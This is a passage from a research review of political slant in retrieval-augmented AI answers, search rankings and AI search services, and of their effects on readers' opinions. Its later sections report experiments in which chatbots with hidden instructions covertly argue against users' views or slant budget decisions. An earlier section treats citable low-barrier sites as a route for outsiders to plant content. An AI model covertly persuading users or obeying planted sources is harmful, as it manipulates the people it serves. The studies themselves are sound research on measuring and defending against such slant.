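Neither larger nor newer models reliably had lower bias ratios. Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers half as long as Llama 2's but had a higher bias ratio, so a short answer won't necessarily even look neutral. Lower coverage didn't reliably come with less slant either. The newer models covered less than the older ones, yet most had bias ratios at least as high as Qwen2's.

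Larger models repeated more slanted facts from every side. From Qwen2.5 7B to 72B, selective bias rose by 8 points for the left, 6 for the right and 13 for the centre, while coverage fell slightly. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, selective bias rose by 3 to 8 points. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, but all six are increases.

Five of the eight models repeated slanted facts from the centre article more often than from the right-leaning one, the reverse of the pattern in the first test. This is another reason to doubt that models consistently repeat right-leaning slant more than centre slant.

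The new models do show a different kind of amplification. Each of the six repeated slanted facts from every side at a higher rate than shared and neutral ones. Qwen3 32B covered 35 percent of the shared and neutral facts but 51 to 65 percent of the slanted ones. Part of this gap may arise because the reference list includes trivial statements that any good summary would drop. In the North Carolina election example, one extracted fact is only that the victory occurred in a district.

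Matching may also understate what newer models cover. Qwen3 32B wrote answers about as long as Qwen2 7B's, with nearly as many facts, but its coverage was 19 points lower. Lai and colleagues suspect that newer models rephrase and generalise more, which makes their statements harder to match to a reference list.

Another test added a passage from the open web to the three articles, without controlling its stance. The bias ratio fell only slightly, from 0.079 to 0.066 for Llama 2 and from 0.100 to 0.092 for Qwen2. A real system that retrieved an extra page would probably still pass on much of the slant in the other pages.

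### What models add to their sources

PoliFrameQA traces facts from the articles into the answer. It can't detect slant that a model adds from outside the articles, because a statement that matches no reference fact counts only toward the length of the answer. An invented partisan claim would therefore lower the bias ratio.

*Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) studied claims that models add without support from their source. Llama 3 8B wrote one question about each of 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, and four models answered each question from its article alone. An automatic checker compared every sentence of the answers with the article. It found no support for 7.8 percent of GPT-4o-mini's sentences, about 14 percent of Llama 3's and Mistral's, and 21.3 percent of DeepSeek's.

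A classifier labelled 67.5 percent of these unsupported sentences as left-leaning, and 63.2 percent even when the source article came from a right-leaning outlet. Wang and colleagues conclude that models fall back on left-leaning assumptions when they lose track of the source. This fits the liberal slant that most generators showed without passages. If they are right, balanced retrieval can't fully control an answer's slant.

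The weak point is the classifier, which Wang and colleagues trained on headlines and article text but applied to single sentences. On whole articles, it labelled 77 percent of left-leaning ones and 30 percent of right-leaning ones as left. On unsupported sentences, the rates were much closer, at roughly 70 percent for left sources and 63 percent for right sources. The models may add left-leaning content regardless of their sources, or the classifier may tend to label short sentences as left when they contain few political cues. Running the classifier on the supported sentences in the same answers would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

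The direction of the slant also differs between studies. Huang and colleagues gave 13 models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and used a different classifier on the summaries. It labelled more content right-leaning than left-leaning for ten of the models, and 66 percent of the content right-leaning for Gemma 3 27B. The centre's share was only 4 to 22 percent, although a third of the articles were from the centre. The task and most of the models differed from Wang and colleagues', so both results could be right. But neither team checked its classifier against human judgements of sentences or summaries like those it scored, so the direction is uncertain in both studies.

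Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its next-word probabilities over many options. In the three open models, entropy averaged 0.64 for unsupported sentences and 0.32 for supported ones. This result doesn't depend on the political classifier, and a system could use entropy to withhold or flag doubtful sentences. Among the unsupported sentences, higher entropy went with more left-leaning labels for DeepSeek and Llama 3 but not for Mistral.

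### Temperature and instructions

Developers can also change a generator's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, tested whether temperature changes how closely answers follow the outlook of their sources. They used scientific rather than partisan material, a set of 1,107 papers about COVID-19, of which 116 promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine.

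The researchers used groups of words that tend to occur together to identify six ways of writing about the subject. One promoted hydroxychloroquine, for example, and another stressed research ethics and open data. The retriever then searched only papers typical of one of the six. Four models answered at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were to those papers.

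Retrieval affected similarity in meaning more than temperature did. With an ordinary prompt and a temperature of 0.5, Qwen2.5's average similarity was 0.79 without retrieved papers and 0.86 with them. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 moved its score with retrieval from 0.83 to 0.86. The other three models' scores varied by less than 0.02 across all five settings. The effect of temperature was statistically significant but too small to make temperature useful for controlling slant.

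Salari and colleagues also used a longer prompt that described the outlook and told the model to reflect it. In their analysis, prompt type accounted for 57 to 70 percent of the variation in similarity, and temperature accounted for 16 to 24 percent. They report that the longer prompt consistently raised similarity, but GPT-4o-mini's scores for similarity in meaning fell slightly, from about 0.80 to 0.79. An instruction to stay strictly neutral lowered similarity, most in shared wording and least in meaning. The model may have avoided the sources' vocabulary while keeping much of their content.

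Similarity is a rough guide to slant, because an answer explaining why hydroxychloroquine doesn't work would share many words and ideas with a paper promoting it. The study also supplied one outlook at a time, so it shows how answers follow one-sided evidence but not which side an answer favors when the model is given more than one.

### Reading each document separately

The remedies so far have the model process all the documents at once. A system can instead extract the main points from each document before it writes the answer. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested this on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They measured how accurately another model could reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone.

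When five models summarised whole debates in one step, two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4, left out many speakers from the middle of the debate. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, and GPT-5 showed little effect of speaking order. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't significantly reduce the effect of order. Summarising each speech first, then grouping the issues, positions, arguments and proposals before writing the final text, did reduce it. But the summaries still tended to represent speakers from left-of-centre parties more accurately, mostly because they left out less of what those speakers said.

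Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, organised a whole system around separate reading. It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is law school worth it?" from about ten documents that disagree. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads short extracts from every document and plans the topics, such as cost and job prospects.
2. For each topic, a "moderator" model picks the relevant documents and writes a separate search query for each one.
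3. A "speaker" model handles one document at a time. It retrieves the three best passages for the query and lists the points they offer for "yes" and for "no".
4. The system collects these points in an outline, marked by topic, document and side, and a model writes the summary from the outline.

The separate queries matter because documents contain different information. For a question about jobs after law school, one document might have figures on the general market and another on graduates of elite universities, and a single query could miss one of them.

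Balepur and colleagues compared MoDS with eight other methods, all using GPT-4, on 290 questions from an existing collection and 183 based on Debatepedia, a website of arguments for and against. They counted the documents each summary cited and compared those documents' stances with an even split. The next table gives the Debatepedia results for summaries with three topics. Imbalance is the KL divergence from an even split, so 0 means the split is even. Like MoDS, the "hierarchical" method summarises each document separately, but it doesn't use tailored queries or an outline.

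| Method | Documents cited, whole summary | Imbalance, whole summary | Documents cited, per paragraph | Imbalance, per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 0.209 | 28% | 0.434 |
| Hierarchical | 79% | 0.091 | 36% | 0.298 |
| MoDS | 87% | 0.070 | 61% | 0.126 |

Most of the advantage over the hierarchical method is within paragraphs, so a reader interested only in the cost of law school would be more likely to see both sides of that topic.

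Reading each document separately accounted for a large part of the gain. Putting extracts from all the documents into one prompt cut the share of documents that contributed to the outline from 78 to 46 percent, and cut the number of points per topic by more than half. Labelling each point in the outline as "yes" or "no" also made the final summaries more balanced, even though only about 80 percent of the labels were right.

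Some of the improvement in imbalance comes from citing more documents. A paragraph that cites a single document gets the worst possible score, 0.69 with natural logarithms, regardless of its content. A paragraph that cites six documents chosen at random from two equally common sides averages about 0.09. MoDS cited about six documents per paragraph, so its score of 0.126 is roughly what wide citation alone would produce. Wide citation is still useful to readers, but the score doesn't show that the system weighed the two sides with special care.

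Citations also can't show which facts a summary kept. A document cited for a date counts as much as one cited for its main argument, and a document labelled "yes" may supply a point for "no". Balepur and colleagues therefore asked 76 people to rate summaries from 1 to 5. On the Debatepedia questions, raters gave MoDS 4.03 for balance, the hierarchical method 3.70 and a single prompt 3.55. For individual paragraphs, the scores were 3.84, 3.10 and 2.78. On the other collection, MoDS was at most 0.1 points ahead of the hierarchical method, which is simpler to build.

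## Audits of search engines and AI answer services

Balepur and colleagues could rerun MoDS with one of its parts removed, but nobody outside Google, OpenAI or Perplexity can do that with the services most people use. Outside researchers can only send in questions and study the results. The advantage of such an audit over a laboratory test is that it records what a real service returns from the live web, under whatever hidden instructions the company has written.

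An audit of a service's answers can't separate the possible causes of a slant. If a service gives a left-leaning answer about rent control, the slant could come from the web pages, the ranking, a rewritten query, the user's history or the generator, and the answer would look the same in every case.

### Scoring the order of a ranking

Ordinary search engines are easier to audit because they have no generator. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, developed a measure called DUO for how a ranking orders opposing views. They first place each document on a line from one side of the debate to the other, using principal component analysis, as Wu and Saxena later did. They then calculate the variance V of these positions among the first two documents, the first three, and so on. Early ranks count for more:

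total = V₂ / log₂ 2 + V₃ / log₂ 3 + … + Vₙ / log₂ n

DUO = (highest possible total − actual total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

The most balanced order of a given set of documents scores 0 and the most lopsided order scores 1. Here are three orders of six documents, with supporting documents at +1 and opposing ones at −1:

| Order | Total | DUO |
|---|---|---|
| For, against, for, against, for, against | 2.86 | 0 |
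| For, for, against, against, for, against | 1.86 | 0.59 |
| For, for, for, against, against, against | 1.18 | 1 |

All three lists have a bias score of 0, so DUO detects a difference that the simple score misses. But DUO can also miss an imbalance that the simple score would detect, because it compares a ranking only with other orders of the same documents. A list of nine supporting documents and one opposing document can still have a DUO score of 0 if the opposing one is in the best available place.

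Ziems and colleagues used DUO to audit Google and seven open retrievers. They collected Google's top ten results for 452 debate questions in October 2023, then had the other systems search the pooled pages. Google had the lowest average score, 0.63, but the others scored only slightly higher, from 0.64 to 0.67. Because all the pages came from Google, the audit compared how the systems ordered Google's selection, not what each would have found on the open web.

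Another experiment tested whether DUO predicts changes of opinion. American participants rated their agreement with a statement from −3 to 3, saw up to ten results in either the most or the least lopsided order, and rated the statement again. DUO did not reliably predict the change across all 225 trials with real web pages, but it did in the 99 trials where the participant opened at least one page (p = 0.036). That makes sense, since a ranking can hardly persuade someone who reads none of the pages. But participants decided whether to click after seeing the list, so those who clicked under the two orders may have differed in other ways.

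### Google and Bing before a European election

*Bias or Balance?* (Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski, 2026) examined which side Google and Bing results took on 38 policy statements. The statements came from the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting-advice test, for the 2024 European Parliament election. The researchers turned each statement into a short query and, in late May 2024, collected the top ten results from Google and Bing on German servers, without personalisation. Five students judged whether each page agreed with the statement, disagreed or was neutral, and the page was given the most common label.

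| Engine | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 21% | 51% | 13% | +0.08 |
| Bing | 36% | 46% | 5% | +0.31 |

The remaining pages were ties. Both engines returned more agreeing than disagreeing pages, and the margin was much larger on Bing. The difference between the engines comes mainly from public authorities, which supplied 81 agreeing pages on Bing and 20 on Google. On Bing, 55 of the 81 were from europa.eu, the EU's own website. A preference for one official domain can therefore look like a political slant or amount to one if the EU institutions favour the proposal in question.

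The comparison between engines is less reliable than it looks in the table. Different students judged the two sets of results, and agreement among the students was only 0.158 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, so some of the difference between the engines may come from how the students judged.

To look for a left-right slant, Schultheiß and colleagues entered each engine's most common stance on every statement into the Wahl-O-Mat, as if the engine were a voter. Google's results matched the Social Democrats at 57 percent, the Greens at 54, and both the Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD at 47. Bing's figures, in the same order, were 54, 57, 45 and 45. The closest match for both engines was a single-issue party for research on ageing that had answered "neutral" to everything, at 92 percent for Google and 79 for Bing. The results were mostly neutral, and the rest leaned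 modestly to the left.

The wording of the queries may explain some of the agreement. The query "EU sanctions Russia", used for the statement that the EU should lift its sanctions against Russia, favours neither side. But "Germany own currency", used for the statement that Germany should replace the euro, and "EU photovoltaic obligation new construction", used for compulsory solar panels, both name the proposal, so pages that promote it are likely to match well. Schultheiß and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the Wahl-O-Mat's editors may have written statements that are easier to agree with than to reject. A second query for each statement, worded from the opposing side, would show how much the wording matters.

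### Wording that reveals the asker's side

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) ran nearly that test offline, with six retrievers and about 17,000 news articles, so their results show what ranking alone can do. The collection had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story.

A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. The queries in each pair were about the same aspect of the same story, but one was worded as a left-leaning reader might put it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. In one pair about a proposed US minimum wage of $10.10, the left-leaning query was whether the rise is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning query was whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

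With every retriever, the results shifted toward the side of the query. The bias score of the top ten was 0.023 to 0.045 further right for the right-leaning queries. This effect is real but small. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the score of a ten-article list by 0.2, so the shift amounts to one swapped article for every four to nine pairs.

The gap looked larger, at 0.069 to 0.195, for questions posted on two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives. Much of that increase arose because, for these questions, Tang and colleagues counted only articles that two language models judged relevant. That often left just one or two per list, so each article moved the score a long way. Over the full top ten, the gap was 0.009 to 0.056. The liberal and conservative posters also asked about different things.

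The queries in these tests only hinted at who was asking, and queries with different hints also asked for different information. Someone who asks about job losses has reason to want articles about job losses, which right-leaning outlets may cover more. When Tang and colleagues controlled for partisan vocabulary, most of the gap between paired queries remained, so word choice doesn't explain most of it. But two queries can ask for different facts even when both use neutral words. The gap could be bias or good service, depending on whether the user wanted an argument for one side or an answer to the question.

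### Which publishers the services cite

A service that writes answers can also receive an explicit description of its user. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) tested such descriptions in May 2026 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search on. Mochizuki and Noguchi asked the models for the positions of five US and eight Japanese parties on subjects such as economic regulation. Before each question, they gave the model one of three user profiles: politically uninformed and neutral, well informed and progressive, or well informed and conservative. The test produced 3,861 answers.

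Their main interest was how easily an outsider could get a page cited. They sorted the cited publishers by how hard it would be to place text there:

| Category | Publishers |
|---|---|
| Primary | The website of the party in question |
| Opponent | Websites of rival parties |
| Low barrier | Social platforms and self-run sites, where owners or users publish freely |
| Medium barrier | News media and other companies |
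| High barrier | Universities and governments |

The services differed widely in the sites they cited. For US parties, 67 percent of GPT-5's citations went to the party's own website and at most 0.1 percent to low-barrier sites. Claude cited mostly medium-barrier sites (59 percent). Gemini cited low-barrier sites the most, at 13 percent of its citations for US parties and 17 percent for Japanese ones. In Japan, however, those sites accounted for only about 10 percent of the cited wording in Gemini's answers, so they influenced the text less than their share of citations suggests.

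These figures measure exposure, because Mochizuki and Noguchi, unlike Wu and Saxena, planted no passages. The safest category includes party websites, which are hard for outsiders to alter but one-sided by design. They are suitable sources for a question about a party's position. If a service cited mainly party websites to answer whether a policy works, its evidence would be one-sided even though it was well protected against intruders.

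Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that governing parties are more exposed than opposition parties, because the services cited the governing party's own site less often. In the United States, the party's own site received 10 percent of GPT-5's citations for the Republicans, against 87 percent for the other four parties together. But those four include the Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties, which get far less press coverage, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of being in government from that of being a large party. GPT-5 also did not replace the Republican site with easy targets. News media and companies received 22 percent of its Republican citations and low-barrier sites almost none, which leaves about two-thirds for government, academic and rival-party sites. The scheme treats government websites as neutral, although a party in power has considerable influence over what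 they publish.

The user profile made almost no difference to the mix of source categories, but the categories are too broad to rule out personalisation within them. Fox News and MSNBC are both news media, so the mix would stay the same even if a service sent conservatives to one and progressives to the other.

### The political leaning of cited news

Other audits do examine the political leaning of the outlets they find cited. The largest, Kai-Cheng Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), analysed 366,087 citations from 12 OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. The citations came from about 24,000 conversations in spring 2025, on a site where people compare two answers to their own question. About 9 percent went to news outlets, and for all three companies these leaned clearly to the left.

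The leaning scores are based on which registered Democrats and Republicans shared links to each outlet on Twitter, so an outlet can count as left-leaning simply because Democrats like its reporting. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used the same scores and also found that two search-enabled GPT models tended to cite left-leaning sources, and that these sources had high credibility ratings. If the outlets that raters trust are also the ones that Democrats share, a system built to prefer credible outlets could cite left-leaning ones without any political preference.

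Some of the lean may also predate the use of any language model. Yang reviews earlier studies that found Google's ordinary results tend to favour left-leaning outlets. One compared Google News with a search tool built on GPT-4o, over more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries, and found the AI tool slightly less left-leaning.

The finding that AI search leans left is about certain services and mostly American outlets, and it does not hold everywhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) covers an Icelandic service with a web-search mode. Of the news references from that mode that could be matched to an audience survey, 57 percent were to outlets with mostly right-leaning audiences. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers. Only 153 references were matched, spread over nine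 outlets, so frequent citation of one or two sites could account for the whole result.

All these audits share two gaps. First, ratings exist for only a minority of websites. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that one large ratings database covered 19 percent of the domains in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and 21 percent of those in the ordinary results. The rest, which might include campaign groups, companies and blogs, have no score. Second, a citation list is an incomplete record of what a model read, because a service can use a page without linking to it or link to a page without using it.

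### One-sided answers to debate questions

An audit can examine the answer itself instead of its sources. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions based on ProCon to nine public services or modes in August 2025. These were either ordinary AI search or "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral toward the view implied in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

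The table gives the results for six of them. "Overconfident" answers were both one-sided and written in the most confident tone. The last column covers these questions and 135 technical ones, and gives the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported.

| Service | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
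| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

Although GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements and 18 sources, more than half of those on debate questions did not include a statement from each side. Perplexity's ordinary search did worse than its deep research mode, giving one-sided answers over 83 percent of the time, nearly all of them in a very confident tone.

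Under this definition, an answer with thirty supporting statements and one opposing statement is not one-sided, but an answer made up entirely of neutral statements is, even though it favours neither side. This may matter for Copilot, which had the highest one-sided rate and no overconfident answers. Only 13 percent of its statements were relevant to the question, about five per answer, so some of its "one-sided" answers may have contained few statements for either side.

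Many of the questions were also leading. One was why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, which a list of reasons would answer directly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues regard such a reply as a failure because it confirms what the user already believes. In an example they give, GPT-5's deep research mode received two questions that leaned opposite ways, and each time it argued for the side the question favoured. The audit is therefore good evidence that services in 2025 followed the premise of a question, but it is no evidence that they favoured the left or the right, because the two answers would cancel out in an average. A version with neutral questions would show how often the services leave out a side without any prompting.

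### Whether slanted citations cause slanted answers

It is tempting to join these results into one story, in which services cite left-leaning outlets and so give left-leaning answers. That story needs three separate findings: that the citations lean, that the answers lean the same way, and that the answers would change if the citations did. Yang's audit supports only the first. DeepTRACE measured a kind of slant in answers that has no fixed political direction. Its last column also shows how loose the link to the sources can be. If almost none of an answer's statements have support in the listed sources, those sources are a poor explanation for its slant. (The support labels came from a language model and correlated with human judgements at 0.62, so they are approximate.)

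A language model's summary can also be less slanted than its source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that browsers with built-in AI reduced slant when they summarised political articles from 15 left, centre and right outlets. A lean in the cited outlets is therefore a reason to check the answers for slant, but doesn't establish that they are slanted.

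A study of Japan's February 2026 general election comes closest to testing the whole process from search to answer. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five model versions from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of 11 parties an invented voter should support. They sent 36,300 requests in the last week of the campaign, with web search on. Most of the invented voters stated a position on one of 12 issues.

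All five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party more often when the voter took a left-leaning position. Opposing a change to the constitution, for example, raised the party's share of recommendations by 37 to 98 percentage points. The party's policies alone don't explain this, because at least one other party shared each of its left-leaning positions. Nor did the models favor the party in general, since they recommended it at most 7 percent of the time when the voter stated no position.

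Miyazaki and Hall attribute the result to which sources AI systems can read. The Japanese Communist Party keeps its website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, open to everyone, while the country's major newspapers block AI systems from their sites. The party's site was among the sources that several of the models cited most. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, gives the same explanation in its summary of the work.

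The explanation is plausible, but two of the study's results suggest it is incomplete. One is that the models' citations don't match their recommendations. GPT-5 Mini drew most heavily on party websites, which were the leading type of source in 42 percent of its responses. xAI's Grok models relied mainly on national newspapers but showed the strongest pull toward the Communists on the constitution.

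The other comes from running the test again in March with web search turned off. If retrieved pages caused the pattern, it should have weakened. It weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. Miyazaki and Hall also tested four larger models. For three of them, the table shows how many percentage points a left-leaning position added to the Communist Party's share of recommendations. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused almost every request without search.

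| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 | +60 |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 | +42 |

Each condition had only 100 voters, so the small differences within each row mean little. The effect was about as large without any retrieved pages, so for these models, balancing the search results might change the citations under an answer without changing the recommendation.

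Open party websites could still be the underlying cause. If the training data included *Akahata* but not the blocked newspapers, the models' answers would reflect that imbalance with or without search, so turning search off can't test this explanation. Turning search off also removes every source at once, so even where the effect weakened, the party's website may not have been responsible. A more direct test would leave search on, block only that site and ask the same questions again.

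## Effects of slanted results and answers on readers

Miyazaki and Hall used invented voters in their election study, so they could observe what the models recommended but not whether real voters would have followed the advice. To test that, researchers have to show people slanted output and measure their opinions. Most such experiments slant the order of search results or the instructions to a chatbot, and hardly any slant only the passages that a language model retrieves.

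### Search rankings and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether ranking alone could change votes. Everyone in an experiment could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said how they would vote, used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and then voted. One group's list began with the pages most favourable to one candidate, and another group's with those most favourable to the rival.

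In the first four experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010, whom few of them knew. In the fifth, held in India during the 2014 election, undecided voters chose among three candidates they knew well. The table counts only people who saw slanted rankings, and the last column gives the votes gained as a share of all those people.

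| Experiment | People | Votes for favoured candidate, before | After | Increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48% | 22 |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63% | 28 |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 | 41 | 37% | 16 |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37% | 19 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 11% | 4 |

Epstein and Robertson report the "increase" column, which divides the votes gained by the votes the favoured candidate already had. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this makes the effect look larger than it is. She calculates that the Indian rankings moved only 2 to 4 percent of all voters, depending on the candidate. The increase figure is still useful in a two-person race, because each vote that switches changes the margin by two. Among undecided voters who start evenly split, a gain of 19 points creates a lead of about 37 points.

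Zweig also points out that the analysis makes little use of the group that saw neutral rankings. In the US online experiment, that group moved 6 points toward Gillard, which may mean the pages made her look like the better candidate. Allowing for this shift, the rankings that favoured Gillard moved people by 18 points and those that favoured Abbott by 19. The order of results therefore still influences people, at least those who know almost nothing about the candidates.

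Real voters also hear from campaigns, news media and friends. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that familiarity and outside influence could weaken or even cancel the effect, and that it might not last. Their results are consistent with such weakening. In the US online experiment, the increase was 39 percent among people unfamiliar with the candidates and 19 percent among the rest, and in India it was 11 percent overall. Their widely quoted figure of "20 percent or more" fits the Indian data only after they remove 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. They reason that a search company could identify such people and not show them the slanted list.

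In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found an increase of 39 percent in a later experiment on the 2015 British election, close to the earlier US figure. A banner warning that the rankings favoured one candidate reduced the increase to 22 percent, and labelling every result as well reduced it to 14 percent. Only alternating the two sides' pages removed the effect entirely, though an alternating list has no favoured candidate.

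*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication on other topics by the same research group, cites 15 works as full or partial replications. In the debate-question experiment by Ziems and colleagues, however, order had a reliable effect only among people who opened a page.

Search engines also put written answers above their results. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, the increase among 421 people was 44 percent with slanted rankings alone and 49 percent when a slanted answer box was added, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw the box opened fewer pages, an average of 3.4 instead of 4.3. A written answer may therefore make readers less likely to come across the other side further down the list.

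### Conversational search and people's own questions

In the first experiment of *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared ordinary search with a RAG chatbot by asking 115 Americans to research one of three topics, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Both systems searched the same 47 documents per topic, with nearly equal numbers for and against, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to be neutral.

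People nevertheless asked the chatbot more one-sided questions. With ordinary search, the share of queries that fitted a person's existing view was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share that opposed it. The gap was 15 or 16 points with the chatbot, depending on whether it displayed its sources. This could affect retrieval in a real system, because Chen and Choi found that queries favouring a side tend to bring back passages from that side.

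Chatbot users didn't change their opinions more than search engine users did, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when everyone then read two new articles, one from each side, chatbot users more strongly favoured the article they already agreed with. On a five-point scale, the gap in agreement between the two articles was 0.8 after ordinary search and 1.8 or 1.9 after using the chatbot.

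In the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot through both the retrieved evidence and the instructions. They removed the documents on one side, kept the neutral ones and those on the other side, and instructed the model in its prompts to favour the side that remained. The next table gives the results for a chatbot that agreed with the user, a neutral one and one that disagreed. The first and third rows give the share on the user's side minus the share on the other side.

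| Measure | Agreeing | Neutral | Disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of own side in queries | 43 points | 16 points | 12 points |
| Move toward own side, six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Lead of own side in essays | 52 points | 35 points | 16 points |

The agreeing chatbot clearly led people to ask more one-sided questions. Its effect on opinions was small, and the difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot did not shift people's opinions toward its side. Their essays contained more of its arguments, but people can include an argument without accepting it.

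The comparisons with the neutral chatbot are also weaker than they look, because Sharma and colleagues reused 75 people from the first experiment as the neutral group. They randomly assigned only the 148 new participants to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot.

People recognised when a chatbot was slanted against their views, but they didn't rate the one that agreed with them as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Source links gave little protection, since people clicked on fewer than one per session on average.

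### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) slanted GPT-3.5 by adding hidden instructions to each message. They used no retrieval. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version without knowing which.

In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), and then discussed them with the chatbot. Fisher and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those in the neutral group. Positive numbers in the table mean a shift to the right, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

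| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | −0.85* | +0.98* |
| Conservatives | Republicans | −0.79* | +0.19 |
| Liberals | Democrats | +0.01 | +1.44* |
| Liberals | Republicans | +0.20 | +1.42* |

These numbers are changes in log-odds, so +1.44 means the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger shift to the right by about 4.2, and +0.98 means it multiplied them by about 2.7.

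The liberal chatbot appears to have had no effect on the liberal topics because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties to the left. The neutral search rankings in the Australian test also shifted people's opinions. A neutral source can change opinions by informing people, so researchers studying slant need a neutral group and can't count every change as bias.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percent of the budget and raised funding for veterans by 5.5 percent. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 percent and cut public safety by 6.6 percent. About half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it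 protected them from its influence.

The study resembles AI search more than its design suggests in two ways. In the opinion task, 81 percent of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6 percent of participants asked for the chatbot's view. In the budget task, the slanted and neutral versions used similar persuasion techniques but stressed different aspects of the choice, much as articles with informational bias select different facts. However, the topics were obscure, participants had to send at least three messages, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

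### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested in everyday use a chatbot that was slanted only through its instructions. They built their own AI assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. In the final survey, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue openly against their view.

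The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an estimate that combines three questions and is only just distinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, whether people should get $1,500 a month, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so that figure alone doesn't show an effect.

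One reason the effect was small is that the covert arguments were rare. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who received at least one such argument was still only 0.068. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

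The effect also did not clearly grow over the eight weeks. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content causes larger and larger shifts. The results may be compatible, because a few passing remarks over two months are a much weaker form of repetition.

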